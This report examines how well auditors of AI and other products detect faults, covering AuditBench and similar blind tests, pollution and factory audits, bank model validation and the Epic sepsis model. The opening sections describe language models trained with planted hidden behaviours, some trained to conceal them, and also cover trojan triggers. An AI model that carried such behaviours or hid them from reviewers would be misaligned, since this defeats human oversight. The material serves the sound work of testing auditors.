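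Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, addressed another weakness of the early games, their reliance on one or two faulty models. They made 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's guesses, up to ten, was correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which generated varied openings for the model to continue.

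The best tools in AuditBench needed only black-box access. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models but made the agent slightly worse on those that researchers had trained hardest not to reveal the planted behaviour. These results suggest that white-box access is of little use to a reviewer who cannot interpret what it reveals. They are consistent with the hidden-objective game, where the decisive advantage was access to the training data, which the AuditBench agent never had. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored a useful tool, used it badly or failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence it produced. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

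Newer models do better. In the test of research records, Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the planted faults and GPT-6 Astra 26%, compared with 17% for human auditors, even though the AI auditors could not run experiments. Shenoy and colleagues think the best models are likely better than their human auditors at identifying sabotage, but with only ten experiments, the margin of error is just wide enough to include no difference.

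False alarms are a problem for AI agents too. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor that read answers from a Llama model with no planted behaviour. It correctly concluded that there was nothing to find only 49% of the time under one set of instructions and 53% under another. Its false findings were mostly vague, harmless-sounding goals that would fit almost any model. AuditBench could not have revealed this weakness, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour.

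### How many faults a fair test needs

A reviewer who should fail can pass even a well-designed test by luck. A reviewer who finds half of all planted faults will find at least 4 out of 5 about 19% of the time, and at least 8 out of 10 about 5% of the time. If each of ten faults is as likely to be found as missed, there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and the reviewer finds at least eight faults in 56 of them.

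Good reviewers can also be unlucky. The table compares a reviewer who finds half of the faults with one who finds 80%.

| Faults in the test | Pass mark | Chance that the 50% reviewer passes | Chance that the 80% reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 74% |
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 68% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 91% |

In a test with ten planted faults, a pass mark high enough to exclude the weaker reviewer also fails the stronger one about a third of the time. A test with twenty faults distinguishes them much better. Most of the human games described above are far too small to distinguish reviewers in this way. The UK game had two faulty models and one team of reviewers, and Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from it.

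These calculations assume that each fault is an independent trial. Twenty faults of the same type in the same model are closer to one trial than to twenty, because a reviewer who knows how to find that type will find them all. Liu and Yang had 72 attempts but only 24 faulty models, so they adjusted for the overlap and put the true detection rate between 80% and 99%.

The organisers must also confirm that each fault is really there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven of the 13 passed, so a reviewer who found nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been right.

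### Proficiency tests for laboratories

Laboratories that test drinking water or blood also need to show that they can do their work well, and they routinely do so through proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories, which analyse it by their usual methods and report back by a deadline. The organiser then compares each result with a reference value. The international standard for organisers, ISO/IEC 17043, covers matters such as whether the samples are uniform and stable, how to score results and how to stop participants from colluding.

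A common score is *z* = (*x* − *X*)/*σ*, where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* the reference value and *σ* the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. If a water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and *σ* is 1, a laboratory that reports 11 scores 1, which is satisfactory, and one that reports 13.5 scores 3.5. By convention, a laboratory that scores 3 or more, or −3 or less, must find out what went wrong.

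A scheme for AI reviewers could copy most of this. An organiser with no stake in the outcome would take a typical product, such as a credit model, and prepare twenty faulty copies and about twenty sound ones. After checking that the faults were real, it would give every reviewer the same models, access and time. Reviewers would use their normal staff and tools, because a test of a firm's three best people shows little about its usual work if it sends its newest recruits to clients. The organiser would publish each reviewer's detection rate and false-alarm rate, then stop using those models in tests.

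Scoring a review would be harder than scoring a measurement of lead in water, because a review is a written argument, not a number. Liu and Yang avoided this difficulty by requiring each problem to be reported in a fixed form that a program could check, under rules they had set before the first run. This works for credit scores and stroke risks, but for a chatbot, someone would have to judge whether "the model flatters users" counts as finding "the model defers to users even when they are wrong".

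The US government has already run something similar for detection software. From 2020, its intelligence research agency, IARPA, funded teams to detect trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The organisers ran the teams' software on models they had withheld from the teams, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A technique that worked on one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, such as language. A proficiency scheme would therefore have to test reviewers separately for each kind of product, such as credit models and chatbots.

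### Planted faults and commercial reviewers

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. In the hidden-objective game, the fault was written out in the training data, which would rarely happen by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their kind of narrow training leaves recognisable traces inside a model, whereas a fault that emerged gradually might not. Planted faults can also be harder to find, because a test model may be trained to hide them when questioned. Few vendors would train a product, such as a hiring program that underrates older applicants, to hide its faults in this way.

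Natural faults can resemble planted ones. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a false shortcut from its data, for example that cows always stand on grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a deliberate trigger, and some methods developed for planted trojans can help find it. An organiser could also test reviewers on old versions of real products whose faults were discovered later, as long as the reviewers had not heard about those faults.

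Most participants in these games were researchers, and none of the games tested a commercial audit firm's normal process. Companies have taken blind tests elsewhere, such as the contractor Peraton in the trojan programme, but that programme assessed detection software, not audits that a client could buy. A buyer can ask a reviewing firm whether it has taken a blind test, who set it, how many faulty and sound models it included, and what access the firm had.

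An excellent score would show that a firm can find faults when it knows it is being checked, but not that it would report them when a paying client hopes for good news. Some forensic laboratories address part of this problem by mixing test samples into ordinary casework, so that analysts don't know which cases are tests. The equivalent for AI would be for a vendor to cooperate secretly with the organiser and hire the reviewer in the usual way to examine a product with a known fault.

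## Field evidence on who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside AI, researchers and regulators have studied auditors whose clients pay them, including auditors of pollution, factory conditions and company accounts.

### A trial with pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed science degrees and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for filing false reports.

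*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then $480) for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to study all 473 plants that required audits by private firms in two industrial regions. They changed the rules for 233 plants, chosen at random, and left the other 240 under the old system.

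| | Old system | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
| Checks on the auditor | The regulator's review was mostly a formality | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning, typically about ten days later |
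| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, and most of the readings were just below it. The colleges found that 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. Under the trial's rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

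Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution where the trial's rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. These firms could measure pollution well enough, but they had little reason to under the old system.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the trial was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

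The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator reserved severe penalties mostly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Honest audits gave the regulator better information, but plants cleaned up only where they had reason to fear a severe penalty.

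### Why the trial cannot separate its parts

The trial is strong evidence against the old system as a whole, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from ending plants' payments to their own auditors. The trial tested all the changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately.

The changes also depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep the extra money without doing better work, or pass some of it back to the plant. Checks would have less effect if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

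When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the trial jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump elsewhere. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, though something else may have changed at the same time. The higher fee alone probably would not have worked, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than taking none, while the trial paid only 21,000 more.

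### Audits of factories that supply big brands

Clothing and electronics brands use "social auditors" to check whether their suppliers follow rules on child labour, working hours, wages and safety. These audits can fail disastrously. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire killed hundreds of its workers, some trapped behind locked exits.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Each factory had at least two audits, so the study could compare audits of the same factory under different conditions. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

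| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more course in auditing skills | 2% more |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| The team included both men and women, not only men | 7% more |

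These results are weaker evidence than the trial. Nobody re-inspected the factories, so a team that reported more violations may have been more thorough or just fussier. The researchers also did not assign auditors or payment at random. They were told that the company picked teams mainly by language and availability, but they could not rule out other differences between the audits.

The effect of payment looks small compared with the results from Gujarat, where the share of readings that auditors reported as over the limit rose from 17% to 32% under the trial's rules. One reason may be that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid probably had little power to replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. If so, choosing the auditor matters more than paying the fee, which would fit the theory of opinion shopping. But the Gujarat trial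 also changed several other things, so the comparison is not conclusive.

### Re-checking company auditors in the US

US companies still pay their own auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in 2002, re-checks some of each audit firm's work. Its inspectors look for cases where the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its latest report on Deloitte that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong.

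Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB found that 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 were deficient, and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms together, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, as Flook (2026) reports in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025.

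The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* against treating these rates as a ranking, because inspectors focus on selected audits and areas of risk. It adds that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That figure is weak evidence about the auditors' work if most accounts were sound to begin with.

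A deficiency rate can fall because auditors have improved or because inspectors have become more lenient. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects leniency. He calculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that chance alone would produce the big firms' latest improvement about once in 14,000 times. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year.

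Over the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. Audit firms can challenge the board's draft findings in private, so the public cannot tell whether the board removed any. Kramer admits the argument is speculative.

Other results are mixed. PCAOB staff saw improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*. But inspectors still found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they selected that year, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). In a 2025 survey of audit regulators from 52 jurisdictions, inspections of listed companies' audits had found more audits with at least one problem since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR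 sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

### Other ways to pay for AI reviews

Brundage and colleagues list four alternatives to having the company under review pay for an AI audit: payment by insurers, by a pool that a regulator runs, by businesses that buy AI for high-stakes uses, or through a levy on the industry. They acknowledge that evidence on how well these work is limited and recommend further research without endorsing any of them.

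They give most attention to insurers and regulators. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate review. But it has that reason only for losses it might have to cover, and few applicants rejected by a biased hiring program would make a claim. Some insurers have also sought to exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that excludes them has no reason to pay for a review.

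A pool run by a regulator is closest to what the Gujarat trial tested. The regulator could choose the reviewer and set the fee, and a vendor could not dismiss a reviewer for a critical report. But reviewers would then depend on the regulator, and a government that wanted fewer critical findings could replace the regulator's leaders or cut its budget.

Buyers have good reason to want the truth about a model before they sign a contract. The factory study is mildly encouraging, since audits that brands paid for reported more violations. But one review of a widely used credit model would benefit every bank that uses it, so each bank may wait for another to pay. A buyer that has already built its business around a model may also be less eager to hear about problems with it.

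A levy would keep buyers from waiting for each other to pay. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small one could pay for many more reviews. The PCAOB already gets its funding this way, from fees on public companies and brokers. The Gujarat trial did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. And if AI vendors controlled the body that spent the levy, they could still steer work towards lenient reviewers.

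Random assignment would also be harder for AI. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms did broadly the same job, whereas only a handful of organisations specialise in testing the most capable AI models. Some study whether models deceive people and others study biological risks, so an organiser would have to choose at random among those with the right expertise, and there might be only one.

Reviewers also need time to learn how a complicated system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, but in the factory study, returning auditors reported slightly fewer violations. For AI, a compromise would be to keep the same organisation for several years and change some of its staff.

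### Which parts of an AI review can someone repeat?

In Gujarat, the colleges could check an auditor's work by measuring the same pollutant at the same place with the same kind of equipment. Many judgements about AI models have no agreed measurement. If two reviewers disagree about whether a medical chatbot is safe enough for patients with chest pain, that does not show that either was dishonest or careless.

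Paying reviewers to agree with one another could make matters worse. Reviewers would be safest reporting what they expect most others to say, and someone who found an unusual fault might lose a bonus for reporting it. In Gujarat, agreement was a good sign of accuracy because both sides were measuring something that did not depend on their opinions.

Other people can still re-run parts of an AI review. Suppose a reviewer reports that changing the names on 10,000 job applications from men's to women's hardly affects a hiring program's scores. A checker with the same applications and the same version of the program could repeat the test and compare the results. A chatbot's answers may differ between runs, so the checker would need to repeat the test several times and allow for some variation. Duflo and colleagues dealt with variation in pollution by averaging the differences across nine pollutants.

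Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to use automated, reproducible procedures wherever they can. The checker must also know whether the vendor has changed the model since the first test. They mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through the interface customers use. A contract could instead require the vendor to keep the reviewed version available.

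Checks should also come without warning. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors would visit and could turn on pollution controls for the day. Similarly, an AI vendor could give reviewers a more carefully controlled version than its customers get. A checker could guard against this by testing the product through an ordinary customer account.

Re-running a reviewer's tests can expose invented or careless results, but it can't show that the reviewer failed to run a test they should have. Auditors in Gujarat did not have to work out what to measure, because official rules listed the pollutants, but reviewers of AI models often do. The statistician who never looked separately at self-employed borrowers reported correct figures, and a checker who re-ran the same tests would confirm them. An inspector who went through the statistician's files, as the PCAOB does with company audits, might notice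 the omission, but only if they knew enough about lending to look for it.

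## What buyers and outside researchers found when they tested vendors' models

Banks, hospitals and academics have tested many commercial models whose faults nobody planted, often with little help from the vendor. Banks have some of the longest experience because regulators expect them to understand the models they buy.

### Banks and closed models

In 2014 that expectation caused a quarrel between large US banks and their suppliers. The Federal Reserve runs yearly stress tests, in which banks estimate their losses in a severe recession. It insisted that banks properly validate any vendor models they used in the 2015 round. Banks asked the vendors to open up their models, but the vendors refused "to a greater or lesser extent", Becker reported in *Black box blues*. Some banks feared they would have to run the tests on unvalidated models, according to *Fed orders banks to break open black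 boxes*.

A vendor that discloses its methods risks having them copied by a competitor or by a customer. But a bank that uses the vendor's model bears the loss if the model is wrong. Jon Hill, who headed the validation of market and operational risk models at Morgan Stanley, advised banks to avoid validating vendor models if they could. He suggested in WatersTechnology's *Coming Soon* that a bank that had to buy one should require the vendor by contract to supply proof of independent validation. This would save the bank work, but the vendor would probably choose and pay the validator.

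The same complaint arose again in 2024, after the Federal Reserve had asked the country's largest banks to estimate how climate change might affect them. WatersTechnology's *US banks seek to open vendors' black box on green data* describes frustration on both sides with the vendors' climate models. In a sentence that beSpacific reproduces, the Federal Reserve said banks could not assess these models independently because the models were proprietary and there was little historical data. The missing data may have been the bigger obstacle, since a bank that knows how its past loans turned out can learn a great deal about a model without seeing how it works.

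### Checking a credit score without the code

Suppose the lender from the earlier example, whose purchased credit model underestimates how often self-employed borrowers default, has records of 10,000 loans. All were made after the vendor finished building the model and are old enough for most defaults to have happened. The model predicted an average default rate of 4% for both employed and self-employed borrowers.

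| Borrowers | Loans | Defaults predicted | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 9,000 | 360 | 325 |
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 40 | 85 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 410 |

Overall the model looks excellent, since a difference of ten defaults could easily be due to chance. Among the self-employed, however, it predicted fewer than half of the defaults. If their true default rate were 4%, about 95% of samples this size would contain between 28 and 52 defaults, so chance is not a plausible explanation for 85. Bankers call this check back-testing. The statistician with no experience of lending could have done it with the same records, but would have needed to know which group to examine separately.

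The bank's own staff may help a validator find a model's faults. In their 2011 guidance (copy hosted by the FDIC, 2024), supervisors told banks to study "overrides", the cases in which staff overrule a model. If overriding the model consistently improves the results, the model probably needs revision. For example, a validator who noticed that loan officers kept overruling the scores of self-employed applicants would know to check how the model scores that group.

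The validator can then vary the inputs, for example by submitting a few hundred pairs of invented applications that differ only in whether the applicant is employed or self-employed. If the score never differs within a pair, the model makes no direct use of that fact. The supervisors also recommended changing several inputs at once, because two facts may have no effect separately but a strong effect together.

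The validator could also build a simple challenger model from the lender's older loans, include employment type among its inputs, and run it on the same 10,000 borrowers. If it predicted about 80 defaults among the self-employed, the pattern was in the lender's data and the vendor's model had missed it. Agreement between the two models would be weaker evidence. The supervisors warned in the 2011 text that a close match can give false comfort, and two models built from similar loans may well miss the same patterns.

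This lets the lender limit the damage, though it doesn't repair the model. The lender could stop approving self-employed applicants automatically and send them to a loan officer. It could also multiply their predicted risk by about 2.1, the ratio of actual to predicted defaults, until the vendor supplies a better version. The Federal Reserve and OCC accept such adjustments, or "overlays", in the 2026 guidance. An overlay this crude is unfair to self-employed borrowers with steady incomes, whose predicted risk would rise because others defaulted.

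The lender's records also show outcomes only for applicants who received loans, so back-testing would not show whether the model had led the lender to reject even a thousand reliable borrowers. The lender could find out by approving a small random sample of applicants below its usual cut-off, though it would lose money on some of those loans.

### Explanation tools that misrank inputs

Many buyers hope to learn more from explanation tools, which estimate how much each input contributes to a model's output. The most popular work with black-box access. Bank of England supervisors discussed AI models with 21 firms on 20 and 22 October 2025 (Bank of England, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). In their slides, the supervisors warned that these tools were "likely to mislead" about which inputs matter (Bank of England, *Model Risk Management AI and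 ML Roundtable*, 2025).

One common tool shuffles an input's values among applicants and measures how much accuracy the model loses. The results can mislead when inputs move together, such as the size of a loan and its monthly repayment. Shuffling loan sizes alone creates applicants who repay £50 a month on a £500,000 loan, and the model's response to such impossible applicants may reveal little about how it treats real ones.

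Two members of the Bank's staff, Cickovic and Serafino, published the experiment behind the warning in *Explainability in machine learning* (2026). They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, so they knew exactly how much each input mattered. In one dataset the inputs were independent, and in the other most were mildly correlated, with a median correlation of about 0.2. They trained four types of model on each dataset, applied four explanation tools to every model and repeated the whole exercise 500 times.

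The tools' rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true order when inputs were independent, but the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when inputs were correlated, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. In some runs the agreement was negative, so important inputs tended to rank below unimportant ones. The Bank of England's slides include an example with sixteen rankings, one for each pairing of tool and model. In three of them, an input whose true rank was 35th or 36th came second.

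Some of this error may come from the models rather than the tools. Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the formula that generated the data, but a model trained on correlated inputs can rely on a stand-in for the input that matters. A tool that ranked the stand-in highly would then be describing the model correctly. A validator with one dataset and one ranking cannot tell whether the error is in the tool or the model, so should not treat the ranking as a list of what drives defaults.

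Some versions of these tools allow for correlation between inputs, but Cickovic and Serafino consider them too slow and fragile for routine use. They suggest examining how a model's output changes under structured "what if" variations, as the lender's validator did with paired applications. The validator still has to change related inputs together, or the pairs will also include impossible applicants.

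### What supervisors found inside banks

The Bank of England's supervisors found firms whose lists of models did not match their own policies, for example by recording AI models as low in complexity when the policy put them all at medium or above. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in May 2025 that the OCC had reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023 and judged risk management satisfactory at many of them. But some banks rated their AI models as low risk, which can mean fewer evaluations and looser governance, and all seven provided only limited information on how they checked for bias.

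In the October slides, the Bank of England's supervisors also said that a check every six months may be too infrequent for a model that keeps adjusting itself, and that such a model may deteriorate abruptly, leaving a bank little time to react. They suggested keeping an approved fallback model ready and, in extreme cases, a "kill switch".

In late 2025 the Bank of England also held three roundtables on what was holding back AI in finance, and published a summary in February 2026. Participants from banks and insurers said a shortage of AI expertise might be one reason that the risk staff who check other departments' work were cautious. Several thought that validation based on understanding a model's inner workings could not continue in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread, and they wanted more testing of outcomes. Firms that find validation slow and expensive have an interest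 in arguing for this change, but the lender's example suggests they have a point about testing outcomes, at least where a bank can observe them.

Participants also complained that negotiations with outside AI suppliers were slow because suppliers varied in how well they knew a regulated firm's obligations. Several proposed that the Bank bring financial and technology companies together to agree on minimum standards for suppliers. Such standards might give a small bank some of the bargaining power it lacks alone. Krishan Sharma, a model risk manager at Citigroup, warns in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) that when many banks depend on the same few AI vendors, one fault can affect all of them, however careful each bank's own controls are.

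US credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, are in a weaker position than banks. GAO reports that they typically lack the resources to build AI systems themselves. Their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), has no legal power to examine the vendors. In 2015, GAO asked Congress to consider granting that power, but ten years later Congress had not done so. The NCUA's guidance on models covered only those that estimate interest-rate risk, and GAO found that even this guidance lacked important detail. When GAO recommended broader and more detailed guidance, the NCUA concluded that guidance for particular uses of AI would work better, CU Times (2025) reported.

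### A sepsis warning in hundreds of hospitals

Bank validators rarely publish their findings, so outsiders cannot judge how good the validators are. Hospital researchers publish much more and have studied one product in unusual detail. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic patient record systems, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

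In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital, according to McKnight's Senior Living. They could test the model without Epic's code because the hospital had the model's scores and records of which patients later developed sepsis.

The usual measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

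In every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. At the alert level the researchers used, the model would have flagged about 180 patients. Only 22 of those had sepsis, and the model would have missed the other 44 patients with sepsis. Doctors and nurses who receive seven false alarms for each correct one may start to ignore the alarms.

Epic replied that the test was hypothetical and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). It objected that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would reduce false alarms. Epic also calculated that the model would probably have identified 183 patients staff might otherwise have missed.

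The reply is fair about the false alarms but doesn't show that the model performed well. The researchers' alert level was within Epic's recommended range, and raising it would have caused the model to miss more than two-thirds of sepsis cases. The 0.63 figure doesn't depend on the alert level, because it summarises performance at every level. The benefit for the 183 patients was real, but they made up only 7% of those with sepsis.

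Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition that it considered more useful to doctors. A hospital may therefore learn little from a vendor's honestly reported accuracy figure about how well the model detects the patients the hospital wants to catch.

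Another explanation is that the model's first version used antibiotics as a predictor, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model's scores may partly have reflected the doctor's suspicion. A later Michigan study tested this using only scores from before treatment and found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients at that stage, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A reviewer who checked only overall accuracy, and not accuracy before treatment, would have missed the problem.

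Other hospitals confirmed that the first version performed poorly, though some got worse results than others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Patel and colleagues report that the results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. They combined these studies into an average of 0.65 for the sepsis model and did the same for four other Epic products. A buyer could not have told from Epic's figures alone which ones to trust. Epic's figure was close to the measured average for a model that predicts when a patient will deteriorate (0.80 claimed, 0.79 measured), but too high for one that predicts death and the need for end-of-life care (0.89 claimed, 0.76 measured).

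### The redesigned sepsis model

In 2022 Epic released a new version that used the clinical definition of sepsis researchers prefer and let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The study's publication therefore probably did not prompt the work, though it may have influenced the design or sped it up.

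The new version did clearly better when Wong and colleagues ran both versions side by side on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the vendor's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders measured.

False alarms remain common. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The alert level needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get very different results. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The accuracy figures therefore exclude 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan.

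All four systems in that study were already acting on the new model's alerts, which can distort a test. If an alert prompts a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, the patient may then meet the definition of sepsis partly because of the alert. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the model at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals for almost six months in 2024 without showing clinicians its scores.

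Over 198,494 encounters, the model scored 0.89 on the definition of sepsis Epic had trained it for, and 0.85 and 0.94 on two other official definitions. Of these encounters, 68% were emergency visits by patients who went home without being admitted. Few of these patients had sepsis, and a model can score highly by ranking them below the very ill. The score was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, and also when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common sign that someone already suspects sepsis. These lower scores are more relevant to a doctor deciding which patient on the ward to see next.

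A modest model can still help if a hospital uses it well. In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, staff at one hospital describe randomly assigning about 600 patients to ordinary care or to care with Epic's warnings. After five months, they concluded that withholding the system would be unethical. The hospital had planned every step of its response to an alert, so the trial tested the model and that response together. Accuracy studies cannot settle whether patients benefit, and few hospitals have run trials like this one.

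The fix has also reached customers slowly. Wong and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one. The researchers had found and published the fault, and the vendor had replaced the model, but buyers still had to switch to the new version.

### Face analysis and the effect of naming companies

Researchers who tested face-analysis software had even less access than the hospitals, because they were ordinary customers of online services. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) could tell whether a face was a man's or a woman's. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, labelled each by sex and skin type, and sent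 them to the three services.

The services' overall error rates ranged from 6% to 12%. They were wrong about lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time, but two of the three were wrong about darker-skinned women more than a third of the time. As with the self-employed borrowers, the reviewers found the fault by measuring one group's errors separately. They also had to build a new set of photographs, because existing sets contained too few darker-skinned women to measure the error reliably.

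In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | In the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
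| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named improved, while Amazon and Kairos, which they had not named, made errors at about the rates the three had started from. This is good evidence that publication can get a fault fixed, but it isn't proof. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in the first round, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The three named companies also knew what kind of photographs the researchers used, and may have improved more on those than on faces in general.

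Amazon disputed the follow-up, arguing that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are, and that the researchers had not tested the latest version of its service. A service can indeed be poor at one task and good at the other. But the audit measured a feature that Amazon sold, and tests with the same photographs had found a similar fault in its competitors' products.

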